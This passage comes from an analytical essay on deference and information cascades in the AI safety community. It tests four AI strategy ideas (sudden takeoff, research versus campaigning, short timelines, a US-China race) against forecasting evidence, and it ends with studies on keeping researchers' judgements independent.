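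Garfinkel's evidence was Yudkowsky's forecasting record. In 1999, for instance, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the world would arrive by 2010, and a couple of years later he expected his own small team to build a superhuman AI around 2010. Garfinkel admitted that he had picked bad predictions and that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first of them. He also noted that Yudkowsky had never asked for deference and had often warned against it.

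In terms of the binary model, Garfinkel was arguing that people had overestimated the precision of a leader's signal. Another AI safety researcher replied that he was measuring the wrong thing, because anyone who breaks new ground will make some bad predictions, and people with cleaner records have often just avoided bold claims. On this view, deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention, and Yudkowsky had been unusually good at finding them. The researcher also warned against penalising people who state their own views without adjusting them towards other people's, since a community that rewards only cautious, averaged opinions will end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring.

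Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but treated whether to trust his probabilities as a separate question. Shah gave an example of why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, which is roughly what he thought Yudkowsky believed, then preventing a pandemic that would cause human extinction makes a difference in only one case in 10,000. Shah put the risk from AI below 50%, so for him it makes a difference in more than half of cases. A funder who adopted Yudkowsky's number instead of Shah's would therefore value work to prevent such a pandemic at least 5,000 times less.

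Each side seems right about a different decision. Readers lose little by following an original thinker's lead on what to read, because they can still reject the idea if it turns out to be weak. If they also copy that person's confidence, they skip the evaluation that would show them it is weak. Garfinkel later wrote, in reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

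### The case for deferring

Deference is not always a mistake. Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, compares it to trusting a mechanic. Somebody who has never looked under the bonnet should do as the mechanic says, but somebody who has spent thousands of hours on cars should sometimes disagree. Joey objects to experienced people still deferring on major questions, such as which problem to work on. In one of the post's examples, an imaginary employee of an effective altruist organisation knows of promising charities that most funders have missed, but gives her donations to professional grantmakers because she assumes they know better. Her decision is modest and reasonable, but it means the community doesn't benefit from what she knew, much as the second diner's private information is lost in Banerjee's restaurant story.

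In the comments, Stefan Schubert argued that many effective altruists defer too little. He wrote that people naturally overrate their own opinions and should give other people's beliefs equal weight. The urn experiments support the first point, since players stuck to their own signals too often. Schubert conceded that he couldn't give examples that would prove his case, because whether someone deferred too little depends on who was right. Kokotajlo questioned whether effective altruists defer more than other groups. In his experience, they are just more likely to say when they are deferring, whereas law or graduate students would state a borrowed opinion as their own. He still wanted people to defer less, particularly on AI timelines.

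Another commenter, Emrik, pointed out a problem with giving everyone's beliefs equal weight. Suppose Ann and Bob both start out thinking a claim is 10% likely. Ann's evidence raises her estimate to 50%, and Bob's separate evidence raises his to 25%. If Ann averages the two, she will lower her estimate, even though Bob's evidence also favours the claim and their combined evidence makes it 75% likely. But if Bob's 25% came only from hearing about part of Ann's evidence, she should stay at 50%. Ann therefore needs to know how Bob reached his estimate before she can tell how to respond to it.

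Joey replied to Schubert that people often assume a topic has had more careful thought than it has. An institute may also hire people who already share its outlook, so agreement among its staff can be weaker evidence than the hours they have spent on the question would suggest.

*Effective altruism has very good epistemics*, a 2026 post by a new employee of the research organisation Forethought, disputes this. Its author used to wonder whether the movement's central ideas had spread by imitation, but became much more confident in them after meeting the people responsible. The post describes the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord as brilliant and meticulous, and says that more than a decade of full-time work went into MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. It adds that effective altruists were right to expect AI to matter enormously when most people were sceptical, a prediction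 that has clearly come true.

If this account is accurate, newcomers were right to defer to these leaders, though their agreement added no evidence beyond the leaders' own agreement. The post also argues that careful crowds tend to be wise. That holds best when members judge separately, yet the post praises these leaders for forming their judgements together. The author concedes that many of the movement's beliefs have largely sociological origins, and that members hold some implausible ones with extreme confidence. A commenter objected that the post treats the movement's embrace of *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a top priority, as evidence of good reasoning, and so assumes that longtermism is correct.

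### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, tested whether people who think about AI risk readily adopt each other's views. If they do, discussion with sceptics should have changed someone's mind. The tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants earned extra money for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

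According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had no material effect on either group's views.

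Some of this stubbornness may have come from the format. Participants remembered long written threads among mostly anonymous strangers, and one participant often waited more than a week for a reply. According to a commenter, about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But everyone could see that capable people disagreed with them, and most gave that disagreement little weight.

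That counts against the idea that such people copy whoever they happen to observe, but it doesn't rule out a cascade within one of the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some of the experts may have brought a shared view with them. The tournament would then resemble the earlier example of opposite cascades in France and Britain, except that contact between the two sides should have sent people back to their own evidence. But people can defend a borrowed opinion as firmly as one they worked out themselves, and nothing in the tournament could show which they were doing.

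Later events have partly supported the experts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up on the 38 questions that now have answers, reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with the experts' 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much risk they saw. The experts' refusal to change their views therefore looks reasonable on the pace of AI, but nobody can yet say whether it was reasonable on the risk of extinction.

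### A small world

Recent reporting suggests that people who work on AI safety still listen mainly to each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, apparently from late 2025, describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers and funders often work in the same buildings, share houses and date each other. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. The article discloses that it is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had little to gain from the criticism.

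Many researchers publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, instead of in journals. To join the Alignment Forum, a newcomer has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. If members find it easier to trust people who agree with them, promotion could be biased here as it is in Akerlof and Michaillat's model. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has collected researchers' reasons for avoiding the usual machine-learning venues. One was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to.

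The article's clearest example of herding is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributes the surge to the opinions of leaders at the AI company Anthropic and associated grantmakers. Two researchers, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked in 2024 that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". These are payoff complementarities, which would attract even people with no opinion about whether the approach would work. Google DeepMind was already pulling back from some of this research when the article appeared, so the enthusiasm is neither unanimous nor irreversible.

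Transformer reports mostly on technical safety research, and AI strategy may differ. It also relies on interviews, and some of those interviewed defend the tight network because it lets people share information quickly. Still, the article is consistent with Clarke's survey, in which many people in 2022 took their timelines from a handful of thinkers. Two of these, Cotra and Karnofsky, worked for the foundation that funded much of the field. People therefore had at least two reasons to agree with them, respect for their judgement and the wish for a grant, and neither the survey nor the reporting can separate the two.

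### What a name on a survey form leaves out

Suppose three people each put Cotra first in Clarke's survey. The first had never tried to forecast AI and used her date because he needed one. The second had read her report closely and found it convincing. The third had worked out a much later date, then moved most of the way to hers because she had spent longer on the question. Only the third had a contrary private signal, but all three gave the same survey answer. To find people like the third, Clarke would have needed to know what each respondent believed before hearing of Cotra's forecast, and by 2022 many probably couldn't have said.

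The date the third person gives still depends partly on their own estimate, so even they aren't in a cascade in the strict sense. People can adjust a date by as little as they like, just as the investors can choose how much to invest, so naive double counting is a more likely danger here than a strict cascade.

A strict cascade is more plausible for choices that people must make one way or the other, such as whether to enter the field or fund a project. Garfinkel and Daniel were partly describing such choices, but neither identified anyone who had judged the arguments weak and then gone along with them because others seemed convinced. Such people may exist, but they would have had little reason to say so at the time, and surveys of the field probably missed those who left over their doubts.

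## Four AI strategy ideas tested against the cascade model

Few AI strategists wrote down what they thought before they joined a consensus, but the ideas they adopted are easier to trace. For each idea, one can ask who argued for it early, how good the evidence was, whether later supporters checked it, and what they did when better evidence came out. In a rational cascade, most supporters would have added no evidence of their own, and one good piece of public evidence would have changed their minds quickly.

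Four ideas have shaped much of AI strategy: that AI will jump suddenly to superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's), that technical research matters more than public campaigning, that advanced AI will arrive soon, and that the United States and China are racing to build it. An idea is weak here if people held it with more confidence than their evidence justified, even if it turns out to be true. By that standard, the strongest versions of the sudden-jump and race ideas were weak. The prediction that advanced AI will arrive soon has held up well, and the evidence is inconclusive on whether technical research deserved priority.

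### A sudden jump to superintelligence

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky developed the idea in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which compares it to the first nuclear reactor. In 1942, physicists in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite layer by layer and saw nothing dramatic. Once each splitting atom set off, on average, slightly more than one other, the reaction grew by itself. An AI that could improve its own design might go from unimpressive to superhuman in the same way, with little warning.

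Bostrom made the argument more precise in *Superintelligence* by writing the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. Suppose the AI does nearly all the work, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, it grows faster. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. The forecast therefore depends on how fast recalcitrance rises, which nobody had measured in 2014. Bostrom still concluded that a takeoff, if one happened, would probably be explosive.

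The evidence consisted of analogies and general reasoning about minds. It was enough reason to take a sudden jump seriously, but it was consistent with a wide range of speeds and couldn't justify the confidence Garfinkel remembered his colleagues having.

In his 2020 Q&A, Garfinkel argued that gradual progress would give developers time to notice bad goals, because a system's goals and abilities take shape together. For example, people training a house-cleaning robot to care only about dust would see their mistake while the robot still couldn't turn a door knob, long before it could take over the world. Garfinkel also thought that smoother progress would make it harder for one group to get far ahead of the others.

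Some people did check the argument. The economist Robin Hanson debated it with Yudkowsky at length in 2008, arguing that AI would improve through many small advances spread across many organisations. Anyone who read both sides had their own reasons for choosing one, but nobody knows how many people read both. After Garfinkel's interview, one reader recorded 80 minutes of replies, arguing that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacked appear neither in *Superintelligence* nor in the 2008 debate. If that is right, Garfinkel may have misread the originals, or he may have accurately described what people around him believed. In the second case, those people were passing on a version that nobody had compared with the source.

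Christiano's 2018 post, *Takeoff speeds*, argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy overnight, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that transforms it more slowly. Many competing groups would profit from the worse version, so they wouldn't wait for the better one. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

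This argument needed no new data, and Garfinkel thought somebody could have made it in the mid-2000s, yet it changed many minds. The shift looks like the fragility of a cascade, but Hanson's objections had been just as public for ten years without the same effect. In the cascade model, public evidence has the same force whoever publishes it. Besides trusting Christiano more, readers may have found his argument easier to accept, since Hanson combined his objections with an unusual forecast that software copies of human brains would come before advanced AI.

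Max Daniel suggested another possibility in the same Q&A, that people such as Christiano might have been explaining publicly what they had always thought. This would match the model most closely, because a well-informed person's private signal would have stayed hidden for years while others inferred from his decision to work on AI risk that he shared the usual reasons for doing so.

Data on Bostrom's fraction began to arrive in 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck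 that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers might draw from this. One is that AI will soon automate AI research, which he considers much more likely than before. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. That depends on a loop with three links:

- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed.
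- **More labour produces more research.** Experiments also need computing power, which has not grown any faster than before. A doubling of speed from extra labour alone rules out the most pessimistic views about this limit, but the limit could still bite later.
- **More research produces better AI.** He thinks this link is only a little stronger than he had believed.

The last link is essentially Bostrom's recalcitrance. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion "still could go either way", though he expects automation to make progress two or three times faster even without one.

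Events so far contradict the most sudden version of the idea. AI spent years at intermediate levels of ability, in public view, and began to speed up its own development by a modest factor before any larger one. This is roughly what Christiano predicted. A very fast acceleration from this point remains possible, and the evidence for it is better than any available in 2014.

The version of the idea that many people held in the mid-2010s was therefore weak. Deference probably contributed to its acceptance, since objections were available and a trusted person's restatement of the case had so much effect. But a vivid argument can also persuade people who think it through for themselves, and we can't tell from the record who did that and who copied others.

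### Technical research before public campaigning

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people would have to cooperate. He dismissed as unworkable plans that needed everyone's cooperation, and was more hopeful about those that a small, capable group could carry out alone. MIRI spent most of the following years on mathematical problems that it thought the designers of a safe AI would need to solve.

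Much of the field shared this priority for a long time. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that until about 2023, the conventional wisdom was that a global pause in AI development was unlikely. People therefore prepared for a world in which companies kept racing and the safest of them would use whatever lead they had for last-minute safety research.

A researcher who used to work for MIRI has since described this from the inside. When people asked in 2016 why the researcher worked on decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, the researcher gave a chain of technical reasons about understanding what kinds of AI were possible. The researcher now wishes they had said, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and that they knew maths. The researcher thinks Yudkowsky had several "founder effects" on the field,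 a term from biology for how a few founders' unusual traits become common among their descendants. One effect, in their view, was that the field did too much technical research and too little to persuade the world not to build dangerous AI. They call this a "distributed correlated failure, caused by deference".

Correlated choices can leave a strategy with nobody pursuing it. Suppose that each of a hundred people, judging alone, has a one-in-five chance of preferring public campaigning. About 20 of them would become campaigners. If they all copy one person who has the same one-in-five chance, there is an 80% chance that nobody campaigns. The typical member is equally likely to be right in both cases, but those who copy are all right or all wrong together.

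The admission is valuable because it concerns reasons as well as conclusions. The technical justification was sincere, and the researcher still considers it true and useful, but it wasn't the main cause of the decision. An outsider who heard that justification in 2016 would have counted it as one more independent judgement in favour of decision theory.

The former MIRI researcher had said that deference was partly unavoidable, since nobody can become an expert on every question that matters to them, and had called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject. Wei Dai disagreed, replying that several of Yudkowsky's strategic choices had looked like obvious mistakes at the time and that he had argued against them in posts and comments. Dai also argued that anyone who planned to spend a career on AI risk could have studied these questions first. He suggested that Yudkowsky was good at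 explaining the background to strategic questions, and that people had wrongly inferred he was equally good at choosing between strategies.

The researcher answered that mastering even one of these questions could take a career, and that they had been very young. The researcher also agreed that people had deferred to Yudkowsky too much, so the two disagreed less than their tone suggested, mainly over how hard the mistake was to see. Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky's warnings had drawn talented young people into building AI. The researcher asked who had predicted this in 2006 or 2010, when a warning might have changed the plan.

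If Dai is right, contrary arguments were public, but most people didn't weigh them. If the researcher is right, most newcomers had no useful signal of their own. Neither account describes people who privately favoured campaigning but suppressed that view because others disagreed. The researcher seems never to have compared the two options, which puts them among the followers in Banerjee's model who have no signal.

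Not everyone followed. In Garfinkel's Q&A, Rohin Shah said he suspected that he and several others, including Garfinkel, had chosen to work with machine-learning systems because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. He wanted to correct the impression that their university subjects explained the choice. But these people were still doing research, so their independent thinking about how to make AI safe is little evidence of whether anyone had thought hard about campaigning.

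Skills and opportunity explain the old priority about as well as deference does. The field attracted people who liked mathematics and programming, and the jobs it could offer them were in research. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a campaign against superintelligence would also have struck most of the public as science fiction. Alexander says the field "rightly concluded" from about 2023 that a pause had become more achievable, because ordinary people had begun to see what AI could do. On this account, people changed their minds because circumstances had changed, and their earlier view may have been correct at the time.

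MIRI also changed, announcing in early 2024 that it would prioritize policy and communications over technical research. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign about extinction risk, with plans for cinema screenings and outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, forum user rcc (2026) welcomed the investment but complained that the advertisement doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would be dangerous.

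Alexander now worries about herding in the other direction. He writes that newer members don't know the field once took the racing scenario seriously as something to plan for, and that older members treat it as debunked long ago. If so, the new consensus has also spread without the reasons for it. He particularly objects to people who insist that a safety-minded company must stop work whatever its rivals do.

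The replies show that the question is at least open again. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the proposal. In Irving's version, a company stops training more capable models and moves staff to safety research and products, then resumes if its pause doesn't lead others to stop. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that people building something that might kill everyone need an extremely good reason not to stop, though he finds the practical differences smaller than they look. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) reports that some of her colleagues still regard the public as a "wild and crazy god" that would be risky to wake, but she thinks involving the public is not very dangerous.

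Nobody knows what a campaign in 2012 would have achieved, so we can't fairly call the old priority a weak idea. But the comparison behind it was weak. Campaigning looked unpromising partly because hardly anyone had tried it, like the unexplored field in Baccara and colleagues' model. Based on the testimony, deference was probably part of the explanation, but we can't tell from one person's memory how large a part.

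### Short timelines

Cotra's 2020 report used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford it. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved up to about 2040 two years later. Kokotajlo expected such an AI much sooner. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that extrapolated recent trends. He wrote that OpenAI's models had gone from roughly a preschooler's ability to a bright high-school student's in four years, and that a similar leap could produce artificial general intelligence by 2027. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent.

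These texts use different methods and reach dates more than a decade apart, so they are not simply copies of each other. They were also easier to check than the argument for a sudden jump. Cotra published her calculations so that readers could change the assumptions, and Yudkowsky attacked her whole approach in 2021. But anyone who adopted her date without checking it would also have adopted any error in her calculations, and one badly estimated quantity could move the date by many years.

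*Situational Awareness* had a detailed public critique within two months. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that it relied on several leaps of faith, including the assumptions that language models could reason and that developers would stop them from inventing facts. He noted that GPT-4 was right less than 10% of the time on sums with five-digit numbers, and that the best model scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles, while people averaged 84%. These were fair tests of the models of the time, but the results were soon out of date. OpenAI's o3 scored above 75% on the puzzles that December, and by 2026 AI was solving mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

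The former MIRI researcher who wrote about founder effects thinks the consensus on short timelines is overconfident and partly illusory. They complain that most resources for reducing AI risk are allocated on the assumption that AGI is less than a decade away, which many people believe only because others do. They would rather criticise the stated views of two named thinkers than "an amorphous unaccountable ooze". The survey evidence on whom people follow makes the claim about deference plausible, at least for 2022.

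But open disagreement was never hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend a rival to the picture in *AI 2027* in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and report that their original essay quickly became the most influential thing either of them had written. Even Kokotajlo was less certain than his reputation suggested. Early in 2026, he thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly all mental work, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. A follower who simply took 2028 as his prediction had copied a position he didn't hold.

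Recent AI progress has been closer to what people with short timelines predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, included his own mistakes.

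| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
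| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves an open mathematical problem of the importance of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

METR's latest measurements support the same conclusion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and shows that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

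Some forecasts were about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for several tests were close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%, but they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effect yet on employment or economic output. AI remains weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is closer to what AI strategists do.

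On most measures, progress was somewhat slower than *AI 2027* predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised this to about 75% as more data came in. Todd estimates 70–90% and still considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

These forecasters kept collecting evidence, which also counts against a cascade, because people in a cascade would have had no reason to do so. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing METR's revised data, newly tested models and a faster estimated trend. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that the forecasters' old method had "huge weaknesses", because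 nobody knew what length of task would correspond to full automation, and added other methods. Earlier, Kokotajlo had moved his dates later when progress seemed slower.

None of this proves that the wider field reached short timelines by sound reasoning, since a cascade can settle on the right answer. In the binary model with a signal precision of 0.7, about five cascades in six settle on the better option. If the first few people were well informed, those who copied them believe something true, but copying wouldn't have protected them if the first few had been wrong.

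A good forecast does give later followers a better reason to defer. Suppose a newcomer thinks a forecaster's signals are equally likely to have a precision of 0.6 or 0.9. One correct call raises the probability of 0.9 from 50% to 60%, and five independent correct calls would raise it to 88%. But the outcomes in the table are not independent, since most reflect the same rise in AI ability. Counting each as a separate success would be double counting again.

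The newest evidence is more conducive to a cascade than the old evidence was, because readers can see the conclusions but can't fully assess the reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

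Many people changed their forecasts anyway. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the METR report the biggest reason for their latest change. They calculate from it that AI is already speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their models, less than three months old, had given this at most a 4% chance. They all now expect that by the end of 2027 an AI company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

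This was a reasonable response to a careful outside assessor. They also checked the result against several simpler projections, which mostly pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But one of those projections uses a graph that Anthropic released, so it isn't fully independent of an assessment of Anthropic. Anyone who counts METR, *AI 2027* and the commentators who cite both as three separate sources would make the mistake that Eyster and Rabin describe. Davidson's more cautious reading of the same report shows that informed readers are still judging for themselves.

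Public evidence since 2022 has favoured short timelines so strongly that shared information explains most of the agreement on them in 2026, without a cascade. Some people surely adopted the idea on trust, and a few may have been more confident in 2022 than their evidence allowed.

### The race with China

Alongside its forecast, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argued that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive military and economic advantage. He expected China's government to eventually realize this and compete as hard as it could, and concluded that the United States had to win. One critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity".

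Aschenbrenner's essay came too late to have started this idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China's State Council announced the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The same year, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors, and in 2021 a national commission chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt called for a large increase in military spending on AI. By the time Aschenbrenner wrote, the United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips for more than a year and a half.

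People who repeated the claim often gained from it. One policy researcher told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and companies that had warned about China, such as Palantir and Scale AI, won large contracts. Opponents of a California AI safety bill told voters in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on his thesis, and Transformer reports that the fund grew to more than $1.5 billion.

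These incentives are a simpler explanation than a cascade, because a lobbyist doesn't need to infer anything from other people's choices, or even believe the argument. How people used the argument fits this explanation. Under President Biden, the race was a reason to keep American chips out of China. Under President Trump, the official in charge of AI policy argued that America would win by getting the world, including China, to run on American technology. When the same premise supports opposite policies, people may be choosing it because it is persuasive, though two camps can also sincerely disagree about how to win a real race.

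Transformer's account has its own slant, since its author was also writing an academic paper arguing that the industry had promoted the race narrative. The account acknowledges that some advocates have legitimate concerns and describes a second source of influence that had less to do with profit. After ChatGPT appeared, three ideas became popular among American policymakers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a lasting "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. Several officials and institutions involved had links to Open Philanthropy or to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

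AI strategy may therefore have contributed the most dangerous part of the argument. A lead of a few months would be decisive if there were a sudden jump to superintelligence, but not in ordinary economic rivalry. Policymakers may have taken the premise of a sudden jump on trust after many researchers had begun to doubt it and its original supporters had partly abandoned it. This is a guess, because Transformer doesn't show what any particular official had read or believed.

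The evidence that China is racing towards AGI is mixed at best. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading existing applications through the economy. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for it.

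Published scorecards of *Situational Awareness* give it good marks for AI and poorer ones for China. In March 2026, one reader had Anthropic's model Claude grade the essay and Google's Gemini criticise the results. Claude rated revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, and the highest figure so far was $60 billion. Commenters found this harsh because several months remained. By July, on Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, but Anthropic alone was still at about $65 billion in September. Whether the forecast failed depends on whether it was for one company or several combined.

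A second scorecard, which its author updates continuously, listed the essay's predictions about AI ability, the growth of computing power and capital spending as on track. It marked the prediction that openly available models would fall far behind as wrong, because Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the best. The predictions of AGI by 2027 and a government-run American project to build it were still undecided.

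Readers of the first scorecard complained that it had underrated the essay's central geopolitical claim. One saw no sign of an arms race, since Chinese companies were largely training their models on the outputs of American ones and no state theft of a leading model was publicly known. Another thought China had become more competitive than in 2024, but that its spending was still tiny by comparison and its government was discouraging companies from importing some American chips. A third cautioned that successful espionage might not yet be visible.

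The essay's success in predicting AI progress is weak evidence for its claims about China. Aschenbrenner could extrapolate trends in computing from public data, but his claims about Beijing concerned the future intentions of a secretive government. A reader who trusted him on China because he had been right about computing would be deferring to him on the wrong subject, much as Wei Dai thought people had done with Yudkowsky.

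A race can also become real because people believe in it. If Washington acts as though Beijing were racing, Beijing has more reason to race, and its response then looks like confirmation. One critic of Aschenbrenner cites Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied how governments had responded to threats such as nuclear weapons. Sears found that cooperation tended to fail when leaders framed a danger to humanity as a contest between nations. The cascade model can't represent a belief that makes itself true, because it assumes that the right answer, like the contents of an urn, stays the same whatever people choose. A self-fulfilling race is closer to payoff complementarity, with governments in place of researchers.

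Recent exchanges suggest that the belief is hard to dislodge. When several American AI company chiefs called for slower development in September 2026, China described the proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. At the end of November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei again rejected a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that the United States should pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland argued that development should resume, slowly, only if talks fail and China seems determined to race.

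Lifland helped write *AI 2027* and expects AI to automate its own development within about a year, but he still wants a deal with China. This shows that AI strategists did not adopt Aschenbrenner's forecasts and the race with China as a package.

The strong version of the race idea, that the US and Chinese governments are both sprinting towards superintelligence, is the weakest of the four ideas because confidence in it far exceeds the evidence about China. The milder claim that the two countries compete over chips, models and markets is plainly true. The strong version is also a poor example of a cascade set off by an early essay. It was common in Washington seven years before *Situational Awareness*, it benefited many of the people who repeated it, and contrary evidence about Chinese policy has barely weakened it, whereas a rational cascade should have collapsed.

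## Practices meant to keep researchers' judgements independent

It is too late to find out what most AI strategists thought of these ideas before they heard their colleagues' views. But a field can ask for such judgements in future, and people have suggested several other ways to stop researchers from copying each other too early, or at least to make the copying visible.

### Collecting judgements before people compare them

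A cascade can start only if people choose after seeing what others chose. If everyone records a judgement before seeing anyone else's, those who happen to speak early have no more influence than the rest.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) studied what happens when people who have already answered a question see other people's answers. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing for the last two. They earned money only for accuracy.

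When students could see other students' answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's combined estimate barely became more accurate. The correct answer also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range, which made the range a worse guide for an outsider. The students still became more confident.

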